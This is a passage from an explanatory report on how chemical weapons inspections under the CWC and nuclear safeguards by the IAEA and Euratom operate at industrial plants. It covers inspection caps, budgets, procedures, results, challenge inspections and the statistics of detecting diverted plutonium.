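The treaty also limits how many Schedule 3 and OCPF visits a country can receive in a year. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the plants the country has declared in the two categories, with a maximum of 20. A country reaches the maximum at 340 plants, and each additional plant lowers the chance of a visit for all of them. The following figures assume that every declared plant is open to inspection and that the country receives as many visits as the treaty allows.

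| Declared plants in the country | Most visits a year | Highest average odds per plant, per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 89% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 57% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 10% |

Most countries stay well below these ceilings, because the OPCW had only 147 inspections to share out in these two categories in 2024. But a country with 1,000 plants would get about 30 inspections a year if plants were chosen at random regardless of country, and the treaty allows only 20. Once a country has more than about 650 plants, the cap puts a plant's chance of inspection there below the 2024 world average.

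China has the world's largest chemical industry, so the cap is most likely to matter there. The cap protects big countries from receiving most of the inspections, which helped make the system acceptable to them, but it also makes plants in the countries with the most places to hide weapons work the least likely to be inspected. More money for inspections would not change this, because a country that already receives 20 of these visits cannot be sent more. Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 visits do not count towards the cap.

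### The dispute over numbers and money

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it then rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 inspections took place in 39 countries, about half of those with plants open to inspection. If the OPCW had continued to make 241 inspections a year, it would have made 528 more from 2020 to 2025.

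In November 2025 the annual conference of member countries approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The OPCW (2025) budget decision set total spending for 2026 at about €83 million, including €33 million for verification, which also pays for checks on old and abandoned chemical weapons. The verification budget for 2027 was only about €1 million higher, despite the 31 additional inspections. If all 31 went to OCPFs, on top of ten more in 2026, a plant's annual chance of a visit would rise from about 3 to 4 percent, and its chance over ten years from 27 to 34 percent.

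Some governments thought the recovery was too slow. In a statement to the conference, India (2025) argued that 241 was a return to the earlier level rather than an increase, and suggested paying for it from the OPCW's 2024 surplus if money ran short. The budget decision had provisionally set aside that surplus to keep members' 2027 contributions at the 2026 level. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the return to 241 and asked for adequate resources for inspections.

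By March 2026 Arias was warning that even the 210 inspections for that year might not be feasible because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions on the OPCW's work in several countries. Refusals of entry by companies were not among the reasons. The OPCW was also already short of money. Late payments in 2025 had forced it to take €3 million from its reserve, and 32 countries were behind on their contributions when the budget passed.

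The shortage became a crisis in November 2026. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported for Reuters that a quarter of the year's budget had not arrived, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The gap was about €20 million, more than twice the reserve of €8 million to €9 million that the OPCW aims to keep. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told staff that operational work would pause in December.

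*Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the American government had also stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons. The United States insisted on compulsory inspection in the 1980s, but it is now the main reason the inspectors are short of money.

The figure of 241 inspections for 2027 predates this crisis, and the conference called the 2027 budget preliminary when it approved it. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a new draft budget for 2027. At the opening of the next conference on 23 November, Dallafior said that the OPCW would use the December pause to reconsider its plans for 2027, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). A return to 241 inspections in 2027 now looks doubtful unless the United States pays.

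## What happens in a chemical plant inspection, and what has it found?

Inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Governments publish little about individual visits, but some explain the procedure to the companies that have to host them, as the UK government does in detail in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

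### From the telephone call to the plant gate

Suppose a British company uses more than 10 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient on Schedule 2 that can also be used to make mustard gas. The OPCW must give the British National Authority at least 48 hours' notice before its inspectors reach the plant. The Authority's officials telephone the company at once, then confirm in writing who is coming, when, and what they will examine. The company has probably met these officials already, because they visit newly declared Schedule 2 plants to explain the process and the company's legal duties.

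The Indian National Authority CWC's *Verification* describes a similar routine. Officials acknowledge the OPCW's notice within an hour, and an advance team of escorts goes to the plant to help the company prepare. A company that refuses, delays or obstructs an inspection commits an offence. India had received 383 industry inspections by June 2024, 217 of them at OCPFs.

A team usually has two to four inspectors, all full-time OPCW staff whom the British government has accepted in advance. Escorts, normally two civil servants and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, meet the team at the airport and stay throughout the visit. They check the inspectors' UN passports, read the mandate (the written order that sets out the aims of the inspection) and compare the inspectors' equipment, which travels in sealed bags, with an approved list. They must get the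 team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival.

### Inside the plant

The company opens the visit with a briefing on its history, layout, products and safety rules. The treaty allows three hours, but one is usually enough. The briefing matters because companies don't have to declare their manufacturing processes, so the inspectors arrive knowing little or nothing about how the plant works.

The inspectors may then take a tour before agreeing a plan with the company and the escorts. They walk through the production units, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment, and can ask staff to unlock disused buildings. They also typically ask to see first-aid rooms, fire stations and security offices. A plant making nerve agent has to contain lethal vapour and be ready to treat poisoned workers, so the questions that the UK government tells companies to expect cover vapour filters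 and detectors, corrosion-resistant reactors, high-security fencing and the medicines kept on site. None of these is proof on its own, because makers of pesticides and strong drugs need much of the same equipment.

The inspectors may watch staff take stock or draw samples, but they don't operate the machinery. Afterwards they examine the company's records. At a Schedule 2 plant, these cover the three previous calendar years and the current year up to the day of the visit. The inspectors' main method is a material balance. If the plant began a year with 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 300 and used 270, it should have 50 left. If only 30 tonnes are in the tanks, the company has to account for the other 20. The inspectors also compare production logs with invoices, delivery notes and waste records, so a company that wanted to hide a diversion would have to falsify several sets of records consistently.

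The method is less precise at large plants. Some material is always lost in processing. If a plant that handles 5,000 tonnes a year can't account for 1 percent of it, an inspector would have to decide whether those 50 tonnes were ordinary waste.

Inspectors occasionally test samples for listed chemicals. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors and escorts watch, and two extra inspectors usually join the team to run the analysis. They need about 20 square metres of laboratory space, ideally at the plant. If nowhere suitable exists in Britain, the government may let the samples go to an outside laboratory that the OPCW has approved. American law forbids sending samples to a laboratory abroad.

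Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes its preliminary findings. The company and the escorts read the draft, correct mistakes and can ask for changes where it contains sensitive business information. The team leader and a British official sign the final version, and the company gets a copy. Before the team leaves, the escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent.

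The team leader then discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may revise the report. The final version usually arrives within two weeks, and both the company and the National Authority can comment on it, though they seldom ask for changes. If no issues remain unresolved, the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the end of the inspection.

### How the visits differ

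The UK government gives the following limits. The last column divides the inspector-days that the OPCW reported for 2024 by the number of visits.

| Category | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Records checked | Average inspector-days, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team lands | No limit | Three years and the current year | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before it reaches the plant | 96 hours | Three years and the current year | 18 |
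| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours | Last year and the current year | 10 |
| OCPF | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours | Last year and the current year | 8 |

The company and the inspectors can agree to extend a visit, and writing the report may take up to another 24 hours.

Most visits are to OCPFs, where the inspectors also have much less to check. The plant declares its total output of organic chemicals only as a range. For plants making chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, one range runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a plant in that range could make several times as much as the year before and its declaration would still be correct. The inspectors confirm the total and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, but they do not draw up a full material balance.

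Five days' notice gives a company that is cheating a long time to hide the evidence. In 2024 the member countries discussed lengthening the notice period, according to the OPCW. That might make travel easier to arrange, but it would also give a cheater more time to clean a reactor.

### The results for 2024

The OPCW has three grades for the problems that inspectors find. The mildest is a recommendation that the company supply better information in its next declaration, often because it got the owner's name, the address or the number of plants wrong. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. It can mean that inspectors found a production unit or a listed chemical that the company should have declared, or that the declared amounts were considerably wrong. The National Authority and the company then have to correct the declaration.

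An "uncertainty" is the most serious and rarest finding. Inspectors can record one when the company lacks the records for a material balance, or when it hasn't let them see enough to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. This finding casts doubt on the whole country's compliance, and in Britain the company could face prosecution.

In 2024, inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 200 visits. They found issues requiring further attention in 11 and asked for better declarations in 108.

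The absence of uncertainties is good evidence that every plant, whoever owned it, gave inspectors enough access and records to do their job. It is weaker evidence that nobody cheated, because a company with complete but false records would not cause an uncertainty.

The UK government says that issues like the 11 more serious cases usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants, which received 52 visits that year. If all 11 arose there, inspectors found a substantial mistake on about one in five visits to those plants. The mistakes could all be innocent, but they suggest that inspectors do compare declarations with what they find at the plant, and that companies' reports aren't reliable enough to accept without a visit. OCPFs may have fewer such problems partly because their declarations contain less that can be wrong.

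Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 visits. From 2015 to 2024 they did so in 55 of 1,923 visits, or just under 3 percent. They took none in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic, but the number had already fallen from 11 in 2015 to six in 2019. On almost every visit, inspectors based their finding that a plant made no forbidden chemical on what they saw, read and heard.

### Why the trade figures do not match

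Exporting and importing countries reported different figures for 70 percent of the larger shipments of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, and the mismatches involved 89 countries. The OPCW reports how many mismatches there were but not what caused them, and it has been working with governments to reduce them.

Two countries' figures can differ innocently because a shipment crosses the border at the turn of the year, or because the countries count differently. Britain has no minimum quantity for reports on these chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, so its totals can include small shipments that another country's rules leave out. One side may report the weight of a whole mixture and the other only the weight of the listed chemical in it. The figures can also differ when goods pass through a third country, if the exporter names the port where the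 cargo was unloaded and the importer names the country that made it.

A company that diverted a shipment would create the same kind of mismatch, and the quantities are large. Governments reported about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in international trade for 2023, 1 percent of which is about 5,700 tonnes. But the companies may have reported accurately, since much of the problem could come from the rules that governments gave them.

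### Does a clean record mean that nobody cheated?

The simplest explanation for the clean record is that almost all the companies are doing what they say. An ordinary manufacturer of paint or plastics has no use for a chemical weapon, and most of the problems inspectors find are clerical. Britain has received about ten inspections a year, and the UK government reports that most ended without incident or unresolved issues. Syria's former government carried out the largest known deception since the treaty took effect. It hid parts of its chemical weapons programme, which may have involved more than 100 locations, according to the OPCW. The case is weak evidence of whether a private company would cheat at a declared plant, but it shows that a determined government can use places outside the routine inspection system.

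Inspections are also meant to deter cheating, and they may have deterred some. A government that wanted to use a Schedule 2 plant for weapons would need several years of false records and the help of managers and staff who could expose it. Building a secret plant would probably be safer but would cost more. Inspection succeeds if these obstacles deter a government, but nobody can say how often that has happened, because a programme that never started leaves no evidence. The case for deterrence is weaker at OCPFs, where the chance of a visit is about 3 percent a year.

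Some visits may have been unable to detect cheating. An OCPF gets five days' notice, and the inspectors know little about the plant before they arrive. They normally stay for a day, look at last year's production and this year's so far, and rarely test anything. Those records wouldn't cover a batch of nerve agent made two years earlier. If the plant had since cleaned its equipment, even sampling might not have detected the batch, for the reasons the Office of Technology Assessment gave in 1993.

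But in this scenario the cheater must also keep workers quiet and explain away any unusual safety equipment. An inspector who walks through a plant may notice things missing from its declaration. Even so, the clean record is weak evidence of compliance at OCPFs. It is better evidence at Schedule 2 plants, where inspectors have up to four days and can follow the chemical from purchase to sale.

### Challenge inspections

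The only way to inspect an undeclared site for weapons is a challenge inspection under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty encourages the accusing country to ask for an explanation first, but doesn't require it. If asked, the other country must answer within 10 days.

The accusing country sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, the 41 member countries that supervise the OPCW between annual conferences. The request must include the information behind the suspicion. If the request is in order, the Director-General passes it to the accused country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

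The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 countries, vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused have no vote. If the members do nothing, the inspection goes ahead. No country has the veto that the five permanent members have in the UN Security Council.

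The accused country can have more time than the 12-hour minimum notice suggests. Under the treaty's verification annex, it can dispute the boundary of the site and negotiate what the inspectors see, but it must give them access within 108 hours of their landing. Together with the minimum notice, that makes 120 hours, the same notice that an OCPF gets before a routine inspection. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, the country must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, which makes it harder to move equipment out unnoticed. Once inside, a larger team than usual can work around the clock for up to 84 hours.

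The accuser may send an observer. The accused country can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. The report goes to every member, and the Council considers whether the accused country broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to ask. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost.

### Why no country has asked for one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons either.

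The threat of a challenge inspection may have discouraged some cheating, but a lack of suspicion can't explain why no country has demanded one. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues about Syria's declarations and resolved seven. The law article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection instead of launching air strikes on Syria in April 2018. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 breaches of the treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Still, no country has demanded to inspect a site in Russia.

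The OPCW explains that governments have asked for other kinds of mission, and that the treaty's drafters worked in a different security and political environment. Its experts have carried out such missions in countries including Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In a technical assistance visit, for example, a government asks for help in examining an incident on its own territory. After three visits to Ukraine, laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The host government requests these visits, so they are easier to arrange than a challenge inspection, but inspectors can't use them to enter a site that the government wants to keep closed.

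The treaty's terms also give a country reasons not to accuse another. Its request for an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, which could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The request is also a public accusation, and the accused country can respond by demanding an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused country can present itself as cleared, even though it had up to five days to prepare. These risks would be the same whether the site was a private factory or an army depot.

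There are practical obstacles too. By May 2025, only 144 of the 193 members had met their duty to provide long-term visas for inspectors or did not require visas, 51 had not named an airport for inspectors to use, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. A missing visa could prevent an inspection at 12 hours' notice. But these gaps would delay a team only after a request, and no member has made one.

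In March 2026, the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war were a serious concern, but that OPCW staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. They had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

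## How do nuclear safeguards work at a plant a company owns?

Nuclear inspectors return to the same plants far more often than chemical inspectors do. In 2024 the OPCW visited 4 percent of the chemical plants open to it. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (Findlay, 2025) reports that the IAEA made 2,324 inspections and applied safeguards at 724 nuclear facilities in 2023. That is about three inspections per facility, although some took place at smaller sites, such as laboratories that hold a little uranium. Much of the difference arises because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants handle, while thousands of ordinary factories could in principle make a poison.

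### Why the owner makes no difference

The IAEA's statute lets the agency apply safeguards when a state or the parties to a treaty ask for them. In the 1960s most safeguards covered single plants. A country that bought a foreign reactor usually had to admit inspectors to it, but could build another one nearby and keep them out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap in 1970 by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. That April the IAEA's board set up a committee to advise on what the new agreements should contain, and the committee had a model text within about a year.

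A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. An electricity company's fuel store therefore falls under the same agreement as a government laboratory, and selling a plant to investors or nationalizing it doesn't take it out of safeguards. The main exceptions depend on the material's purity, amount or use. Full accounting starts only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so mines have lighter duties. A state can ask to exempt very small amounts, and it may withdraw material for a military use that the treaty allows, such as fuel for a submarine.

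The model text also limits inspections to protect industry. West Germany and Japan were building up commercial nuclear industries and did not want inspections to handicap their companies against competitors in the nuclear-armed states. According to an IAEA account from 1971, inspectors normally check a plant only at "strategic points" agreed between the state and the agency, and the agency may ask only for the information it needs. The agreement also caps inspection time. The cap for a reactor is a sixth of a person-year, or about 50 days of one inspector's work.

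### The company, the regulator and the agency in Japan

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a private company whose main shareholders are Japan's electric utilities, owns the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. Reprocessing means dissolving spent reactor fuel in acid to recover its plutonium and uranium. The company designed Rokkasho to take in 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Construction began in 1993 and was still unfinished at the end of 2025, but test runs from 2006 separated several tonnes of plutonium, so the plant already needs inspectors. The company is not purely private, because a state-backed fund has held most of the voting shares in its largest shareholder, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), since 2012. The safeguards rules did not change when the fund took control.

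Japanese law requires a company to measure its nuclear material, keep records, report every change and admit inspectors. The company reports to the national regulator, which passes the figures to the IAEA through the foreign ministry. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026), in *Results of Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025*, counts 2,177 holders of controlled material, who filed 4,958 accounting reports that year. Many of the holders are small users far from any power station.

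Japan also inspects its own plants. In 2025 the regulator's staff spent 144 person-days on safeguards inspections, including accompanying IAEA teams, and a designated non-profit foundation, the Nuclear Material Control Center, spent another 1,810. Reprocessing plants took up 717 of those 1,954 person-days, although neither of Japan's two large ones was operating. Commercial power reactors took up only 183. Plutonium in liquid or powder form needs much closer attention than fuel in sealed rods. The foundation also analyzed 169 samples that inspectors had taken, and agreed with the IAEA that none differed significantly from what the companies had declared.

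The IAEA makes its own checks and reaches its own conclusions rather than simply accepting Japan's results. At Rokkasho it shares an on-site laboratory with the Japanese inspectors, so neither has to ship radioactive samples across the country.

Sometimes inspectors cannot measure the nuclear material at a plant. Three reactors at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in 2011, and inspectors cannot count the fuel that melted into the wreckage. Instead, they use continuous cameras and radiation monitors, along with extra measures specific to that site, to confirm that nobody removes nuclear material without declaring it.

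### Urenco and the European inspectors

Urenco enriches uranium, meaning it raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that splits easily in a reactor or a bomb. The British and Dutch governments have long each owned a third of the company, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, have owned the rest. The company runs plants at Gronau in Germany, Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England and Eunice in New Mexico.

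The German and Dutch plants come under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which was founded by treaty in 1957 and now includes all EU members. The Euratom treaty and its regulations bind companies directly, whereas the CWC reaches them only through national law. Urenco must give the European Commission the basic technical details of each plant, keep records of its nuclear material, and report stocks and movements of that material directly to the Commission. The Commission employs its own inspectors, who have a right of access at all times to places, data and the people who handle the material. If a company refuses access, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order.

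Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants, so a private plant can run entirely on material that belongs to an international body. This makes little commercial difference, because the companies have an unlimited right to use and consume the material they have lawfully acquired.

The Commission can also punish a company, most severely by taking away its nuclear material or putting the plant under outside administrators for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel maker, under administration for sending enriched uranium to the United States without reporting it, apparently by mistake. The company sued, and the court upheld the Commission in 1993. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has comparable powers. Euratom has them because its members gave a common institution authority inside their own territory, which few governments have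 agreed to elsewhere.

The IAEA works alongside Euratom under an agreement signed in 1973. It receives the companies' accounts through the Commission, and the two bodies often inspect together and share equipment, though each draws its own conclusions. Special rules at centrifuge plants like Urenco's limit how much of the machines inspectors can see. Britain has left Euratom, and since the start of 2021 its Office for Nuclear Regulation has done the accounting and inspection that the Commission used to do at Capenhurst.

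### From the design to the annual stocktake

Safeguards start before a plant has any nuclear material. A government must give the IAEA the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build the facility or authorize a company to build it. Iran is the only country that refuses to accept this rule, which replaced one that let governments wait much longer. Inspectors then visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings, because an undeclared pipe is much easier to find before builders pour concrete over it. They keep checking for alterations throughout the plant's life, and made 676 of these visits in 2023.

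The government and the agency also agree how to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where the operator measures everything that enters or leaves. The operator reports changes in each area as they happen, and about once a year it takes an inventory of all the material there while inspectors check a sample of its measurements.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material on every visit. After checking a store of fuel, they put a numbered seal on it and leave a camera running. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the pictures show no unexplained movement, the earlier measurement is still valid. If a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure everything again. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's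 *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Accounting for nuclear material at an ordinary power station mostly means counting fuel assemblies. Each assembly arrives sealed, with its own serial number, and leaves the reactor in the same form, so a missing one would leave the count one short. Spent assemblies glow blue under water, and inspectors check the glow through a special viewer to make sure nobody has substituted dummies.

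Nobody can count the material in an enrichment or reprocessing plant this way, because it flows through pipes and tanks as gas, liquid or powder. The accounting there relies on a material balance, like the one that OPCW inspectors draw up at Schedule 2 plants. The difference between the stock that should be there and the stock that the operator measures is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

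MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium and receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel. It ships 7,900 kg, including what it measures in its waste, and finds 290 kg at the end of the year. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. That could mean theft, but it could also mean that a scale was slightly off or that plutonium stuck inside a pipe. Some difference is normal, and in some years the plant will seem to have more plutonium than it should.

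### How large a loss could go unnoticed

The IAEA judges losses against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also sets timeliness goals for how soon it should detect that this much material is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
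| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The amounts allow for some waste in making a first bomb. Critics think they are too large, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and a skilled designer could use less. Inspectors could also meet the one-month detection goal for the most dangerous materials and still be too late, because the agency itself estimates that a prepared state could turn pure plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks.

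Nuclear material is hardest to account for at a large reprocessing plant. A plant that handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year, 1 percent of it plutonium, processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. For planning, the IAEA assumes that the measurement error on a well-run plant's plutonium balance has a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the plutonium processed, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if no plutonium were diverted, the MUF would be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about a third of years.

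The inspectors therefore need an alarm level. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when nothing is missing, the level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A theft would have to reach 3.29 standard deviations, about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. A theft of 8 kg would set it off about 6 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent rate of false alarms. To detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95 percent confidence, the plant would have to cut its measurement error from 1 percent to 0.03 percent, which no plant of this size can do.

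A pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England began leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed concrete cell, probably in the summer of 2004. By the time the operator found the leak in April 2005, about 160 kg of plutonium had escaped. Staff had sent a camera into the cell because the plant's accounts showed a shortfall. They had missed earlier signs from the instruments. The plant was state-owned, and the plutonium never left the building.

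### Shorter balances and process monitoring

Calculating the material balance more often can improve the odds of detecting missing plutonium. Monthly balances at the same plant would each cover about 667 kg of plutonium, with an error of about 6.7 kg if the error rate stayed at 1 percent.

| Balance | Error | Loss that gives 95 percent detection | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
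| Monthly, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month | 6.7 kg | 21.9 kg | 2.7 |
| Monthly, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year | 6.7 kg | 28.5 kg | 3.6 |

The second row looks better than it is, because twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, give a 46 percent chance of at least one. The last row corrects for this by raising the alarm level. Both monthly rows are also optimistic because they leave out the error in measuring the material inside the plant at the end of each month. Operators can't empty the pipes every few weeks, so they have to estimate part of that stock while the plant is running.

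Monthly balances are much better at detecting a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who took 2 kg a month would have three significant quantities after a year, but each monthly test would have only a 9 percent chance of raising an alarm. Adding the months together helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out, but not if a badly calibrated gauge makes the same error every month, because that error grows along with the total.

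Process monitoring doesn't depend on the material balance. At Rokkasho, instruments on the tanks record the level, density and temperature of the solutions, and the inspectors receive the data. If 50 litres leave a tank when the operator has declared no transfer, the record shows it within hours. A thief could replace the missing solution with another liquid, but would have to match its density too. However, it is hard to turn an odd reading into a probability that plutonium is missing, and the inspectors must make sure the operator hasn't tampered with the signal.

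The building is also an obstacle to theft. Spent fuel is so radioactive that the first stages of reprocessing take place behind thick concrete, with remote-controlled equipment and few exits, which the agency can monitor with cameras and radiation detectors. Together these measures make theft from Rokkasho much harder than the accounting alone would suggest, but they can't give the kind of numerical assurance that inspectors get from counting fuel assemblies at a power station.

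### Inspectors, money and conclusions

The IAEA's workload has grown, as Findlay's figures show.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 692 | 724 |
| Inspections | 1,962 | 2,324 |
| Visits to check plant designs | 604 | 676 |
| Complementary access visits | 57 | 136 |

Complementary access visits, which can reach places that hold no declared nuclear material, more than doubled. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA has fewer than 300 inspectors among about 2,500 staff, so each averaged roughly 50 days. Safeguards take about €160 million a year from the agency's regular budget, a little over a third of the total. That is about five times what the OPCW planned to spend on verification in 2026. Findlay notes that the agency's money has not kept up with its work. Iran alone cost €17.1 million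 a year because of the extra checks that the 2015 nuclear deal required.

Each year the IAEA reports what it was able to conclude about the states where it applies safeguards. Its results for 2025, as Japan's regulator summarizes them, were:

| States | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|
| 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| 95 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
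| 11 | No conclusion, because an old exemption limits inspections |
| 1 (Iran) | Declared material remained in peaceful use at sites unaffected by the June 2025 attacks; no conclusion for some of the attacked sites |
| 8 | Limited conclusions about selected material or plants, because these states have nuclear weapons or are outside the treaty |

The strongest conclusion requires an Additional Protocol, the optional agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Japan has received that conclusion every year since 2003. For the 95 states in the second row, the IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material, but could not rule out hidden material or plants. The 11 states without a conclusion have declared little or no nuclear material and still use an early agreement text that suspends most inspections. The IAEA explained in a 2025 report that it no longer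 feels able to vouch for them.

Iran is the serious case, and the state owns its enrichment plants. Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify the highly enriched uranium there. On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran of the agency's goal of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of that material within one month (IAEA 2025). In November it reminded Iran that the country also had to report "without delay" on the attacked plants and the material in them (IAEA 2026). The agency listed the attacked sites as a proliferation concern in its conclusions for 2025.

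All these conclusions are about states, not companies. Urenco or Japan Nuclear Fuel can therefore show a customer that its country has a clean record, but cannot get the IAEA to certify the company itself.

### What reactor startups change

Private companies, many of them young, are designing small reactors that they hope to build in large numbers. Findlay doubts this will happen quickly. NuScale, the first new company to have a reactor design certified in the United States, lost its only firm utility customer in 2023 when the expected price of the electricity rose. If many small reactors are built, safeguarding them would cost the IAEA more than safeguarding a few big ones with the same total output, because each site needs cameras, seals and visits.

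Some of the designs would be easy to safeguard. A small version of an ordinary water-cooled reactor uses countable fuel assemblies, and inspectors could seal a core that runs for years without refuelling. Other designs use fuel that is harder to count. The American company X-energy plans a reactor with about 220,000 fuel pebbles the size of billiard balls, which move through the core while it runs and are too numerous to check individually by serial number. But a fresh pebble contains only about 7 grams of uranium, enriched to about 15.5 percent, so a thief would need about 69,000 of them for one significant quantity. Molten-salt reactors are harder to safeguard, because in many designs the fuel is dissolved in the hot liquid that circulates through the plant. Accounting for that fuel would involve measurement errors like those at a reprocessing plant, but at a power station that might have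 very few staff.

The IAEA tries to get companies to plan for inspectors from the start, an approach called safeguards by design. Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator writing in *Viewpoint*, argues that it reduces the burden on operators and the risk of costly changes later. For example, a designer can leave a clear line of sight for a camera or a place to attach a seal. Similarly, at the large plant in Japan that will turn plutonium into reactor fuel, the main instruments for measuring containers of plutonium powder arrived from the United States in 2025, while the plant was still being built.

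Safeguards by design is guidance that companies can ignore. A startup designing a reactor in the United States for sale in Ghana has no obligations to the IAEA during the design work. Ghana would have to send the agency the design once it decided to build the reactor, but by then the company might have spent years settling the details.

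## When may nuclear inspectors visit sites with no declared nuclear material?

Ordinary safeguards track the nuclear material that a government has declared, so they can miss a programme it keeps secret. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s. It belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year without finding anything wrong. They could go only to agreed points in declared buildings. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere on the site and at undeclared locations, partly with equipment from foreign companies. Other countries learned how far this work had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections.

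A comprehensive safeguards agreement already lets the IAEA request a special inspection at places it does not routinely visit. But such a request comes close to an accusation, and the agency has hardly ever made one. When it asked in 1993 to see two suspected waste stores in North Korea, the government refused and announced it would leave the NPT.

Governments therefore negotiated the Additional Protocol. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes the talks. IAEA staff wrote the first drafts, which would have let inspectors take samples almost anywhere in a country for any purpose. A committee of member states narrowed these powers in 1996 and 1997, and the IAEA's board approved the model text, known as INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. A state without nuclear weapons can decline the protocol, but if it accepts,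 it must accept every measure. The nuclear-armed states choose which measures to accept.

### What a state has to report

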